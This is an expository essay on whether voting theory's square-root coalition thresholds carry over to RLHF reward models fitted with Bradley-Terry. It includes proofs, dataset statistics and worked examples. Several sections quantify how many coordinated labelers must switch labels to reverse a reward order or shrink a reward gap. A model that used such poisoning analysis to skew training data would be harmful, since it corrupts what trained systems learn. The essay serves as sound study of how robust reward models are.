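# Whether square-root coalition thresholds apply to reward models trained on contested comparisons

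## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what a coalition could change

A reward model gives each response from an AI system a numerical score, called a reward. To train the model, developers show people a question and two possible answers, ask which answer they prefer, and adjust the model to give higher scores to answers like the ones they picked. The developers then train the AI system itself to produce answers with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn raw language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT.

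Since the scores come from people's choices, a coalition, meaning a group that coordinates its choices, can change them. In many of voting theory's models of elections, a coalition needs only about the square root of the number of voters to change a close result, but a fixed fraction of the voters to change a lopsided one. Among a million voters, that could be a thousand people in the close election and a hundred thousand in the lopsided one. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for reward models, and much depends on how developers make them.

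### From choices to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human choices and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model respond to a large set of prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds a step before the fitting, in which developers combine different people's judgments of the same item into a single verdict or a percentage.

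Reward models learn from comparisons, each made up of a prompt and two candidate responses. A label is one person's recorded choice in one comparison, and that person is a labeler. Labelers often mark how much better the preferred response is, for instance on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because when both are wrong, the labeler picks the less bad one.

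Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, adding a small final layer that outputs one number. To get from labels to numbers they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers response A to response B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of zero means even odds, and a large positive gap means that nearly everyone prefers A. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing. Solved for the gap, the formula gives the log-odds of being preferred, ln(P / (1 − P)).

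Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice developers minimize the sum, over all labels, of the logistic loss:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response has the higher reward.

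Suppose 1,000 people compare A with B and 700 choose A. Let d be A's reward minus B's. The total loss is 700 ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 300 ln(1 + exp(d)), which is smallest when 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.7, so d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The fitted probability that A is preferred equals the share of people who chose A, so A gets the higher reward exactly when a majority chose it.

So for a single pair, fitting a reward model amounts to counting votes and taking a logarithm. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs with one set of parameters, so it resembles an election less directly. Under ideal conditions, it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a classical voting rule.

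### Contested and consensus comparisons

A comparison is contested when honest labelers would split close to evenly, and it is a consensus comparison when a large majority of them would agree. In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a user writes about struggling with a loss, and one response offers comfort from faith while the other stays secular. This comparison is probably contested, but it would be a consensus one if one of the responses were garbled.

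Both definitions depend on what a whole population would choose, which data seldom settle. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of labelers on the majority side in three datasets with human labels. It was 63 percent in MultiPref and 74 percent in HelpSteer2, two collections of general chatbot responses, and 84 percent in a set of Reddit summaries. But small groups produce majorities by chance. Four fair coin tosses put 69 percent on the majority side on average, and three put 75 percent there. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, so its figure is no higher than coin tosses would give. HelpSteer2 has 3.5 on average, and its figure is only slightly above the roughly 72 percent that coin tosses would give. Three or four labels are therefore too few to tell a contested comparison from a mild consensus,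 though these figures hardly show that the labelers were guessing, partly because ties complicate the calculation. The Reddit summaries have seven or eight labels each, and their figure is well above what coin tosses would give.

Knowing that two models are equally good may not help a developer or coalition guess, without asking many people, whether a comparison of their responses is contested. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of them. The experts' majority label differed from the crowd's about as often for closely matched models (48 percent) as for widely separated ones (51 percent). Those two rates depend on how one breaks ties within a pair of labelers. On the 2,885 comparisons where each pair was unanimous, so there were no ties to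 break, experts and crowd chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time.

A coalition can label only the comparisons it is shown, and these may also include fewer disputes over values than real life does, because language models tend to produce similar answers. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four responses, sampled in the usual way, included one expressing traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average.

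### What a coalition might want

A coalition's most obvious aim is an order reversal, a change in which of two responses gets the higher reward. Its members can pursue this with switched labels, in which a labeler reports the opposite of their honest choice. Each switched label takes a vote from one response and gives it to the other, so it moves the margin by two. In the example with 700 labels for A, the margin is 400, so switching 200 labels produces a tie and switching 201 puts B ahead. Developers commonly use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, and only the order of the rewards matters for that use.

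A coalition may aim only to make a reward gap smaller or larger. If it switches 100 labels, A still wins by 600 to 400, but the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. How much this matters depends on the training that follows, in which developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal outcome of such training. The odds of producing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(β × gap), where β measures how strongly the training favours reward.

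With β = 5 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, the trained system favors A by about 69 to 1 if the labels are honest and by about 7.6 to 1 if 100 of them are switched. B's share of the two rises from 1.4 percent to nearly 12 percent, even though A still ranks above B.

The coalition presumably wants to influence what the trained system says, and the rewards alone do not determine that. If the starting model almost never produces a response, the response may stay rare even when its reward multiplies its probability many times. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the starting model's responses all get nearly the same reward, however accurately the reward model orders them. In principle, then, a coalition could slow training by shrinking the gaps between rewards, while leaving the responses in the order that honest comparisons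 would give. Halpern and colleagues, in the paper on calibrated rewards, put more weight on order, observing that it largely shapes what trained systems do. The two positions are compatible, but a result about one coalition aim does not automatically apply to another. Results about voting concern who wins, so they bear most directly on order reversals.

### Where a square root comes from

Suppose 10,000 people label the same comparison, each choosing between A and B as if by tossing a fair coin. The margin is the number of labels for A minus the number for B. It is zero on average but rarely exactly zero. Each label adds +1 or −1 to the margin and has a variance of 1. The variances of independent labels add up, so the margin has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. About two thirds of the time, the margin is between −100 and 100.

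If 50 labelers who would have chosen A report B instead, they move the margin by 100, which is as far as chance typically moves it. This raises B's probability of winning from 50 percent to about 84 percent. These 50 are half a percent of the labelers, and they don't need to know how the others will choose.

At a 60-40 split, the same coalition achieves nothing. A leads by 6,000 to 4,000, and chance still shifts that margin of 2,000 by only about 100 in either direction. The coalition would have to erase the lead by itself, which takes 1,000 switched labels, a tenth of the total.

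The difference grows with the number of labels. With a million labels, a coalition would need to switch 500 (one in 2,000) in the evenly split comparison and 100,000 (still one in ten) in the 60-40 comparison. A threshold is called square-root if the required coalition size is proportional to the square root of the number of votes or labels, and linear if it stays a fixed fraction of that number. Voting theorists have proved versions of this contrast for broad families of voting rules.

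Whether a split is close also depends on the number of labels. At 51-49, 10,000 labels give an expected margin of 200, which is only two standard deviations, so a small coalition has a fair chance of changing the result. A million labels at the same split give an expected margin of 20,000, or twenty standard deviations.

### Who are the voters?

We need to define the "number of voters" before we can say whether reward models show the same contrast between contested and consensus comparisons. In the coin-toss example, 10,000 people each answer one question once. Real data look very different. Zhang and colleagues compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones: Anthropic's HH, and PRISM, a survey-like collection with labelers from many countries.

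| Dataset | Comparisons | Labelers | Comparisons per labeler | Square root of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) | 412 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 165 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 (median) | 483 |

If each label in HH is a vote, the average labeler casts more than three times as many votes as the square root of the total. If each person is a voter, the square root of the number of voters is about 11. If each comparison is a separate election, each election has one voter, because HH has one labeler per prompt, as does PRISM. Community Alignment is unusual in having 2,582 prompts with at least ten labelers each.

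One label per comparison seems to be the normal case. In one experiment, *ResponseRank* (2025) draws one of MultiPref's four labels at random for each comparison to imitate typical data collection. Other developers gather several labels and then discard some. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people, from a pool of more than 6,400, to label each comparison. They kept the three labels that agreed best and dropped the comparison if even those three differed widely. This rule usually discards a lone dissenter's label, but if three of five labelers gave identical labels, it would keep those three.

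The number of comparisons can also grow without more labelers. Labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The developers averaged the loss within each prompt so that long rankings did not dominate. Feedback also doesn't always come from hired labelers. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 used an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings judge single responses rather than compare them, but they give ordinary users some of the influence that labelers have.

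Repeated labels from one person also violate the coin-toss arithmetic's assumption that every toss is independent. For example, 100 people might each label 100 comparisons between a short answer and a long one. They are drawn at random from a population in which half always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one. There are still 10,000 labels, but each person's 100 labels all go the same way, so the margin between short and long typically varies by 1,000 instead of 100. Five people can match that variation by switching their 500 labels. The number of people needed here depends on the square root of the number of labelers, rather than of the number of labels.

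## The square-root law in voting and the conditions it needs

The coin-toss arithmetic covers a majority vote between two options. With three or more candidates, an election also needs a rule for turning voters' rankings into a winner. Voting theorists have shown that nearly all the common rules have a square-root threshold when the election is close.

Under the square-root law, a coalition much larger than the square root of the number of voters is usually enough to change the winner, and one much smaller than that is usually too small. The first claim holds for almost any rule that treats voters equally, but the second depends on how the rule picks a winner.

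### Scoring rules

Under a scoring rule, each position in a voter's ranking is worth a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. Plurality gives one point to a voter's first choice and nothing to the other candidates. With m candidates, the Borda count gives m − 1 points to the first choice, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. Veto gives one point to every candidate except the last choice. With two candidates, all three rules are the same as majority voting.

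*Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) examines how often a coalition of voters can change the winner of an election. Honest voters vote randomly and independently, while the coalition's members know how everyone else voted and may submit any rankings.

Each coalition member can close the gap between two candidates by at most the number of points for a first place. The coalition therefore cannot change the winner if the leader's margin among honest voters exceeds that number times the coalition's size. By the central limit theorem, the gap between two candidates' scores varies randomly over a range proportional to √n, where n is the number of voters. The probability that k members can close the gap is then at most of order k/√n, which approaches zero if k grows more slowly than √n.

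In a Borda election with three candidates and 10,000 honest voters who rank at random, the gap between candidates A and B has a standard deviation of about 141 points. Ten coalition members can close a gap of 20 points, but A leads B by 20 points or fewer only about 6 percent of the time.

This argument for "too few" works even if voters have different leanings, as long as they vote independently and there is some minimum of randomness in how many more points each gives one candidate than another.

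Procaccia and Rosenschein studied coalitions larger than √n but smaller than any fixed fraction of n, assuming that all honest voters draw their rankings from the same distribution. If several candidates tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always elect whichever of them it prefers. Its members all rank that candidate first and take turns ranking each rival last. If only one candidate has the highest expected score, the coalition almost never changes the result. The theorems don't cover coalitions whose size is proportional to √n.

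### Generalized scoring rules

Many voting rules don't assign points to positions. Instant-runoff voting, for example, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) covers such rules by letting each ballot contribute a list of scores. The rule adds up the lists, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. For instant-runoff voting, the totals count the ballots that would rank each remaining candidate first after every possible set of eliminations, so three candidates require twelve totals.

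An equivalent definition is more geometric. A generalized scoring rule is one whose winner depends only on which side of finitely many hyperplanes the vote counts fall. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, writes out the Borda count for three candidates in this form. Let x_ABC be the number of voters who rank A first, B second and C third, and similarly for the other five rankings. The differences between the candidates' scores are

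A − B = x_ABC + 2x_ACB − x_BAC − 2x_BCA + x_CAB − x_CBA

A − C = 2x_ABC + x_ACB + x_BAC − x_BCA − x_CAB − 2x_CBA

B − C = x_ABC − x_ACB + 2x_BAC + x_BCA − 2x_CAB − x_CBA

Each difference is a linear function of the six counts, so it equals zero on a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space of possible counts in two. Apart from ties, the signs of the three differences determine the winner. A wins if A − B and A − C are both positive, and B wins if A − B is negative and B − C is positive.

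Almost all familiar rules have this form. An exception is Dodgson's rule, under which duplicating every ballot can change the winner.

Xia and Conitzer proved that if a coalition's size grows as n^p in an election with n voters, with p below 1/2, the chance that it can manipulate the election is at most of order n^(p − 1/2). That bound can shrink slowly. With p = 0.4, a coalition among a million voters has about 250 members, and a tenfold larger electorate lowers the bound by only a fifth. If p is between 1/2 and 1 and votes are uniformly random, the probability that the coalition can elect any candidate it chooses approaches one. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, gives the chance of failure as exponentially small in n^(2p − 1).

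### Why a large enough coalition succeeds

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, closed the gap at √n. They make four assumptions:

1. The number of candidates, m, stays fixed as the number of voters grows.
2. The rule is anonymous, so only the number of ballots of each kind matters.
3. Voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and every possible ranking has a probability of at least δ, for some δ > 0.
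4. Every candidate wins with a probability of at least ε, for some ε > 0, however many voters there are.

The assumption about winning chances restricts the result to close elections. Under majority rule with an expected split of 51-49, the trailing candidate's chance of winning goes to zero as n grows, so no fixed ε satisfies the assumption for all n.

Their Theorem 1.1 shows that a coalition of order √n is enough to control the election. For any tolerated failure probability η, there is a constant c, independent of n, such that a coalition of c√n voters, chosen in advance, can elect any candidate it likes with probability at least 1 − η.

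In the proof, D is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for a given candidate to win.

**D stays close to its average.** Changing one ballot changes D by at most one. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on functions of independent random inputs, then gives

P(|D − average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/n)

so D rarely strays from its average by more than a few multiples of √n.

**The average of D is at most √(n ln(2/ε)).** D is zero whenever the candidate already wins, which happens with probability at least ε. If the average were larger, the inequality would make the probability that D is zero less than ε.

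D is therefore small for every candidate. For any b > 0, D is at most √n × (√ln(2/ε) + b) with probability at least 1 − exp(−2b²). If b = √ln(2m/η), the bound holds for all m candidates at once with probability at least 1 − η/2.

**A particular coalition can make the changes.** So far, the ballots that need changing could belong to anyone. If a coalition is larger than this bound by a factor of (4/δ) ln(2m!/η), then with probability at least 1 − η/2 it has enough members with each possible honest ranking to supply all the changes. Since the rule is anonymous, these members can change their ballots in place of outsiders with the same rankings.

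Multiplying the two factors gives

c = (4/δ) ln(2m!/η) × (√ln(2m/η) + √ln(2/ε))

This constant is very loose. For two candidates, fair coin tosses and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 91. The coalition only needs to be larger than the other voters' margin, which happens 90 percent of the time at c = 1.64. With three candidates and uniformly random rankings, the formula gives about 386, so the required coalition is larger than the electorate until there are roughly 149,000 voters. The theorem establishes how the required size grows with the number of voters, but it gives a poor estimate of how many people are needed.

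The proof is still very general. It requires D to concentrate and each outcome to have a non-negligible probability, but the rule only has to be anonymous.

### Why a small coalition fails

Anonymity alone doesn't guarantee the "too few" half of the law. Suppose A wins if the number of votes for A is odd, and B wins if it is even. This rule is anonymous, and with coin-toss voters each candidate wins half the time, but any voter can reverse the outcome by switching their vote. Mossel and colleagues use a version of this rule for any number of candidates to show that the "too few" half needs some condition on the voting rule's structure.

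A rule doesn't have to be so erratic to have an unusual threshold. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) describes a skewed majority rule under which B wins only with a lead of at least n^γ votes, for some γ between 1/2 and 1. With γ = 0.75 and a million coin-toss voters, B needs a lead of about 31,600, and a coalition must usually change nearly 16,000 votes. That number grows faster than √n but more slowly than n. Xia proved that such intermediate growth can't occur under generalized scoring rules with whole-number scores. When votes are drawn independently from one distribution, the number of changes needed for a given goal under these rules is almost always zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite, meaning that no number of changes would be enough.

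The reason is geometric. The shares of the electorate holding each ranking are the coordinates of a point. Chance typically moves this point about 1/√n from its expected position. A coalition of k voters can move it by at most 2k/n, measured as the total absolute change in the shares. The hyperplanes separating one winner from another stay fixed as n grows.

If the expected position lies on one of these boundaries, the candidates tie in expectation, and the actual point usually lands about 1/√n away. To cross the boundary, the coalition needs 2k/n to be comparable to 1/√n, so k must be comparable to √n. If the nearest boundary is instead at a fixed distance g from the expected position, k must be about gn/2. For a 60-40 split between two options, the distance from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2, so k must be about a tenth of n.

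Mossel and colleagues make this exact by magnifying deviations from the expected position by a factor of √n. As n grows, the distribution of possible elections approaches a fixed normal distribution. Boundary hyperplanes through the center stay in place, and all others recede to infinity. A coalition of c√n voters can change the result only if the election falls within a distance of 2c from a remaining boundary. For small c, the probability of this is at most proportional to c.

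Their Theorem 1.2 holds for every generalized scoring rule that meets the four assumptions. As n grows, the chance that some coalition of c√n voters can change the winner approaches a limit of at most K × c, where K depends on the rule and on δ. For every positive c, the limit lies strictly between zero and one, and it rises smoothly with c, so coalitions gain power gradually at the scale of √n. In the coin-toss election, a particular coalition of c√n voters can decide the result 8 percent of the time at c = 0.1, 38 percent at c = 0.5, 68 percent at c = 1 and 95 percent at c = 2.

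Walsh had already seen the smooth rise in simulations of the veto rule with three candidates and voters of unequal weight. In 10,000 elections per data point, a coalition of k voters elected its chosen candidate with a probability close to 1 − (2/3) exp(−k/√n). This probability is one third at k = 0, because the chosen candidate may win without the coalition's help, and about 75 percent at k = √n. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) found a probability of around one half at √n for instant-runoff elections with as many candidates as voters.

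### Ties, leads and motives

Xia's 2023 paper gives the likelihood for a coalition of any size B. With uniformly random votes and a fixed number of candidates, the chance that some coalition of at most B voters can change the winner is of order

min(B/√n, 1)

meaning that it stays within constant factors of this expression once n is large enough. The result covers every scoring rule with whole-number points, instant-runoff voting and several other common rules. Up to about √n, each extra member adds roughly 1/√n to the chance of success. Xia also proved that the expression is an upper bound, again up to a constant, for every generalized scoring rule, whether or not the election is close. The constants may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Since so many rules share the same expression, it can't show which of them is more vulnerable, as Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules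 Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, points out.

The formula holds under two definitions of a successful coalition. In coalitional manipulation, every member must prefer the new winner to the old one. For the margin of victory, the members can be any voters whose changed ballots would alter the result, whatever they prefer. Switched labels correspond to the margin of victory, because in a choice between two options, a voter who prefers B already votes for B and so has no vote to switch to B.

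The definition matters when the election isn't close. Xia distinguishes four ways in which the likelihood can depend on the coalition's size, which plurality elections can illustrate under the stricter definition of manipulation:

| Case | Chance that a coalition of size B succeeds | Example under plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Always zero | There are only two candidates |
| Exponentially small | Shrinks exponentially with n, even for unlimited B | A is the first choice of 60 percent |
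| Transition at √n | Rises until B is about √n | A and B are each the first choice of 40 percent, and C of 20 percent |
| Transition at n | Exponentially small until B passes a fixed fraction of n | A has 40 percent, B 35 and C 25, and C's supporters prefer B to A |

In the last example, somewhat more than 5 percent of the electorate must move from C to B. If A has 60 percent of the vote, the election is safe from manipulation because the remaining 40 percent can't outvote A even if they unite. If A's own supporters may join the coalition, a tenth of the electorate is enough, and the transition occurs at a coalition size of order n.

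Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, examined how large a lead must be to withstand every coalition with a motive. In the model, each voter adopts one favored ranking with probability θ and otherwise ranks at random. For plurality with four candidates, the critical value is θ = 0.2, where 40 percent of voters rank the favorite first and exactly 40 percent prefer any given rival to the favorite. Below that value, manipulation is almost always possible in large elections, though the coalition may have to be large. At θ = 0.1, the favorite leads by 32.5 to 22.5 percent, so about a tenth of the electorate must switch to one rival.

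A coalition's aim can also change the formula. Xia found that, for nearly all scoring rules, the chance of making the last-placed candidate win, rather than just changing the winner, is of order min(B/√n, 1) raised to the power m − 1. With three candidates, halving a small coalition cuts this chance to about a quarter of its previous value.

### What independence and full support contribute

When votes are independent, the margin typically varies by about √n. A shared influence, such as a news story, can make it vary much more. For example, it might give every voter the same chance of choosing A, somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. With a million voters, the margin is then about equally likely to fall anywhere between −200,000 and 200,000. Changing 500 votes from A to B raises B's chance of winning from 50 percent to only about 50.25 percent, compared with 84 percent if the votes are independent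 coin tosses. Even though each candidate still wins half the time, a coalition on the scale of √n is no longer enough to have much influence, and a fixed fraction of the electorate is needed instead.

Dependence can also make the "too few" half fail. If the electorate consists of couples who always cancel each other's votes, the margin is zero and one changed vote decides the election. The same happens without dependence if half the voters are certain to choose A and the other half B. The theorems therefore require some randomness in individual votes as well as independence between them.

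Voters needn't all be undecided. In Xia's 2023 model, each voter can have a different distribution, and the formula min(B/√n, 1) still gives the highest likelihood that any assignment of the permitted distributions can produce. This holds if some mixture of those distributions makes all rankings equally likely. Two equal groups with opposite leanings can meet this condition, as long as neither group is completely predictable.

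Both halves of the law use full support, the assumption that every ranking has a probability of at least δ. In the "enough" half, it ensures that a coalition chosen in advance includes people with every honest ranking, so the coalition can make whatever changes are needed. In the "too few" half, it guarantees a minimum of random variation in every direction, so election results can't concentrate on a boundary. Both bounds weaken as δ shrinks.

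Mossel and colleagues show that their results don't always require full support. If voters are spread evenly along a political spectrum and prefer the candidates closest to them, some rankings never occur, but the results still hold for the candidates who keep a non-negligible chance of winning.

Xia also considers an adversary who may alter a fixed fraction of the ballots before the coalition acts. In an election that would otherwise be close, the adversary can bring the count to the edge of a tie, so the chance of a successful manipulation no longer shrinks as n grows, even for a coalition of one.

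## The case that the threshold carries over: Bradley-Terry fitting ranks like the Borda count

The best argument that the square-root law extends to reward models is that fitting one can produce the same ranking as a Borda count. If the developer can adjust each response's reward without affecting the others, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by their Borda scores. The Borda count is a generalized scoring rule, so both halves of the law apply to it.

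### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses, and let P(y over z) be the share of the population that prefers response y to response z. Assume for now that the developer knows these shares exactly. To form a comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from the same distribution, such as the outputs of a language model. The Borda score of y is the chance that a random person prefers y to a response drawn this way:

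Borda(y) = average over z of P(y over z)

If the draw happens to produce y itself, it counts as half a win.

The developer chooses the rewards that minimize the average logistic loss. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss on a comparison with z in proportion to the fitted chance that y wins minus the actual share that prefers y. At the minimum these changes must cancel, so

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)] = 0

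where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. In other words, each response's average fitted chance of winning equals its Borda score.

Now let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)), which is the fitted chance that a response with reward t beats a random opponent. The condition becomes

Borda(y) = f(r(y))

The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

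This proof doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) emphasize this point in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. The fit combines people's choices by Borda score no matter how they disagree.

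The proof requires the loss to have a minimum at finite rewards. If everyone prefers A to every other response, the loss keeps falling as A's reward rises. A small penalty on squared rewards solves this problem, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order is still the Borda order, because the penalty only adds another increasing term to f.

They also tested the result on simulated choices among numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.8 were worth their face value, while larger ones were equally likely to be worth double or nothing. The larger numbers had the highest average value, but their Borda scores were only middling because they lost about half their comparisons. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

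According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the condition that fitted and actual wins must match appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues (2009) gave a version close to the one above, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.

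*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colors, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives red the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. Red's reward is about 0.3 above blue's, which implies that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do.

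A coalition that wants to put blue ahead must therefore overcome red's lead in total wins. Blue's majority over red doesn't settle the matter.

### From population shares to label counts

Developers have labels rather than exact population shares, but the same calculation works. Let n_ij be the number of labels that compare responses i and j, and let w_i be the number of labels that favor i. The fitted rewards satisfy

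sum over j of n_ij × σ(r_i − r_j) = w_i

so each response's fitted number of wins equals its observed number. Some fitting procedures are built directly on this condition. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals, starts with equal strengths s_i = exp(r_i). It then repeatedly replaces each strength with w_i divided by the sum over j of n_ij / (s_i + s_j). When the strengths stop changing, fitted and observed wins agree.

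Suppose A and B each meet every other response equally often. If A has the higher reward, every term on the left-hand side is larger for A than the matching term for B, so A must have more wins. The same reasoning applies if B has the higher reward, so A outranks B exactly when w_A is greater than w_B. If people compare all pairs equally often, this holds for every two responses, and the rewards rank all responses by their win totals.

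With three responses, let x_AB be the number of labels that prefer A to B, and so on. Then

w_A − w_B = x_AB − x_BA + x_AC − x_BC

This is a linear function of the label counts, so it equals zero on a hyperplane. The fitted rewards are nonlinear functions of the counts, but their order depends only on which side of such hyperplanes the counts fall. The fitted order is therefore a generalized scoring rule. The ballots are labels rather than rankings, but Xia's 2012 paper notes that the definition extends easily to other kinds of ballots.

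The voting theorems also require independent ballots. If every person labels every pair, a ballot is one person's full set of labels. If that person's choices are consistent, they amount to a ranking, and the top response gets exactly the points the Borda count would give it. The theorems then apply directly, with n as the number of people.

If each person gives only one label, we can group the labels into bundles with one label per pair. Provided the labels are independent and people are assigned to pairs at random, the bundles are independent and have the same distribution, so they can serve as ballots. Switching k labels changes at most k bundles, so a coalition too small to win by changing whole bundles is also too small to win by switching labels. Conversely, a coalition with enough labels on every pair can fill enough bundles of its own to win. With three responses, there are a third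 as many bundles as labels, which changes the threshold's constant but not its square-root scaling.

The "winner" of this election is whichever of A and B has the higher reward. The election is close if A and B have the same expected number of wins. Full support means that some people dissent on every pair. When both conditions hold, a coalition needs on the order of √n labels to control which response ranks higher. If one response has a fixed lead in its expected share of wins, the coalition needs a fixed fraction of the labels.

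### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people compare each pair of three responses, so there are 30,000 independent labels in total. The population's preferences are as follows.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first response | Expected labels for the first | Expected labels for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 percent | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| A and C | 60 percent | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| B and C | 70 percent | 7,000 | 3,000 |

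The expected number of wins is 11,500 each for A and B, and 7,000 for C. At these expected counts, the fit gives A and B the same reward, 0.62 above C's, because A's advantage over B in direct comparisons exactly offsets B's better record against C.

Chance will usually break the tie. Each A-B label adds one to the margin, w_A − w_B, or subtracts one from it, with a variance of 4 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.99. Each A-C label adds one or zero, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and each B-C label subtracts one or zero, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The margin therefore has a variance of 10,000 × (0.99 + 0.24 + 0.21) = 14,400 and a standard deviation of 120.

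A coalition that switches 60 labels from A to B, or one label in 500, moves the margin by 120. This raises B's chance of getting the higher reward from 50 percent to about 84 percent. With a hundred times as many labels, the coalition would need to switch 600, or one in 5,000, to have the same effect.

Now suppose only 60 percent prefer B to C. B's expected wins fall to 10,500, which leaves it 1,000 behind A, or about eight standard deviations. The coalition has to switch about 500 A-B labels to produce a tie, or 50,000 with a hundred times as many labels. The split between A and B is 55-45 in both versions of the example, so their results against C determine whether the square-root or the linear threshold applies.

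With a third response, C, people who prefer B to A can also help B by misreporting. If they prefer A to C, they can report the opposite. Each such label takes one win from A, so 120 of them have the same effect as 60 switched A-B labels. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of misreporting under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers have the same incentive.

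The developer's choice of responses can matter as much as the coalition. Suppose the developer adds a near-duplicate of C, and people compare every pair of responses equally often. In the original version of the example, B's expected number of wins is now 18,500 and A's is only 17,500. This breaks the tie, so a coalition supporting A faces a linear threshold. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a weakness that Bradley-Terry fitting inherits from the Borda count. It matters especially for language models, which often give the same answer in many wordings.

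The square-root threshold also applies only to reversing the order of the two responses. Switching 60 labels changes the reward gap between A and B by only about 0.016, which is enough to reverse their order. To change the gap by 0.1, a coalition has to switch about 360 labels, or about 36,000 if there are a hundred times as many labels in total. The number of labels it must switch to change the gap by a fixed amount grows linearly with the total, even when the two responses are tied.

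### Unequal sampling

Developers rarely collect the same number of labels for every pair. Win totals then mean little, since a response can have more wins simply because more people saw it. Win rates can mislead too, because some responses face weaker opponents. Consider these labels:

| Comparison | Labels | Wins for the first response | Wins for the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 40 | 60 |
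| A and C | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| B and C | 145 | 135 | 10 |

A wins 850 of its 1,000 comparisons, or 85 percent. B wins 195 of 245, or about 80 percent. But A's rate is high because nine out of ten of its comparisons are against C. The Bradley-Terry fit corrects for this. Strengths of 9 for A, 13.5 for B and 1 for C reproduce all three rows exactly, so B's reward exceeds A's by ln(13.5/9), or about 0.41.

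In this case the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so collecting more labels on one pair wouldn't change the expected order. When choices don't follow the model, the order can depend on which pairs the developer samples most. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit minimizes the average mismatch between fitted and actual preferences, weighted by how often people compare each pair.

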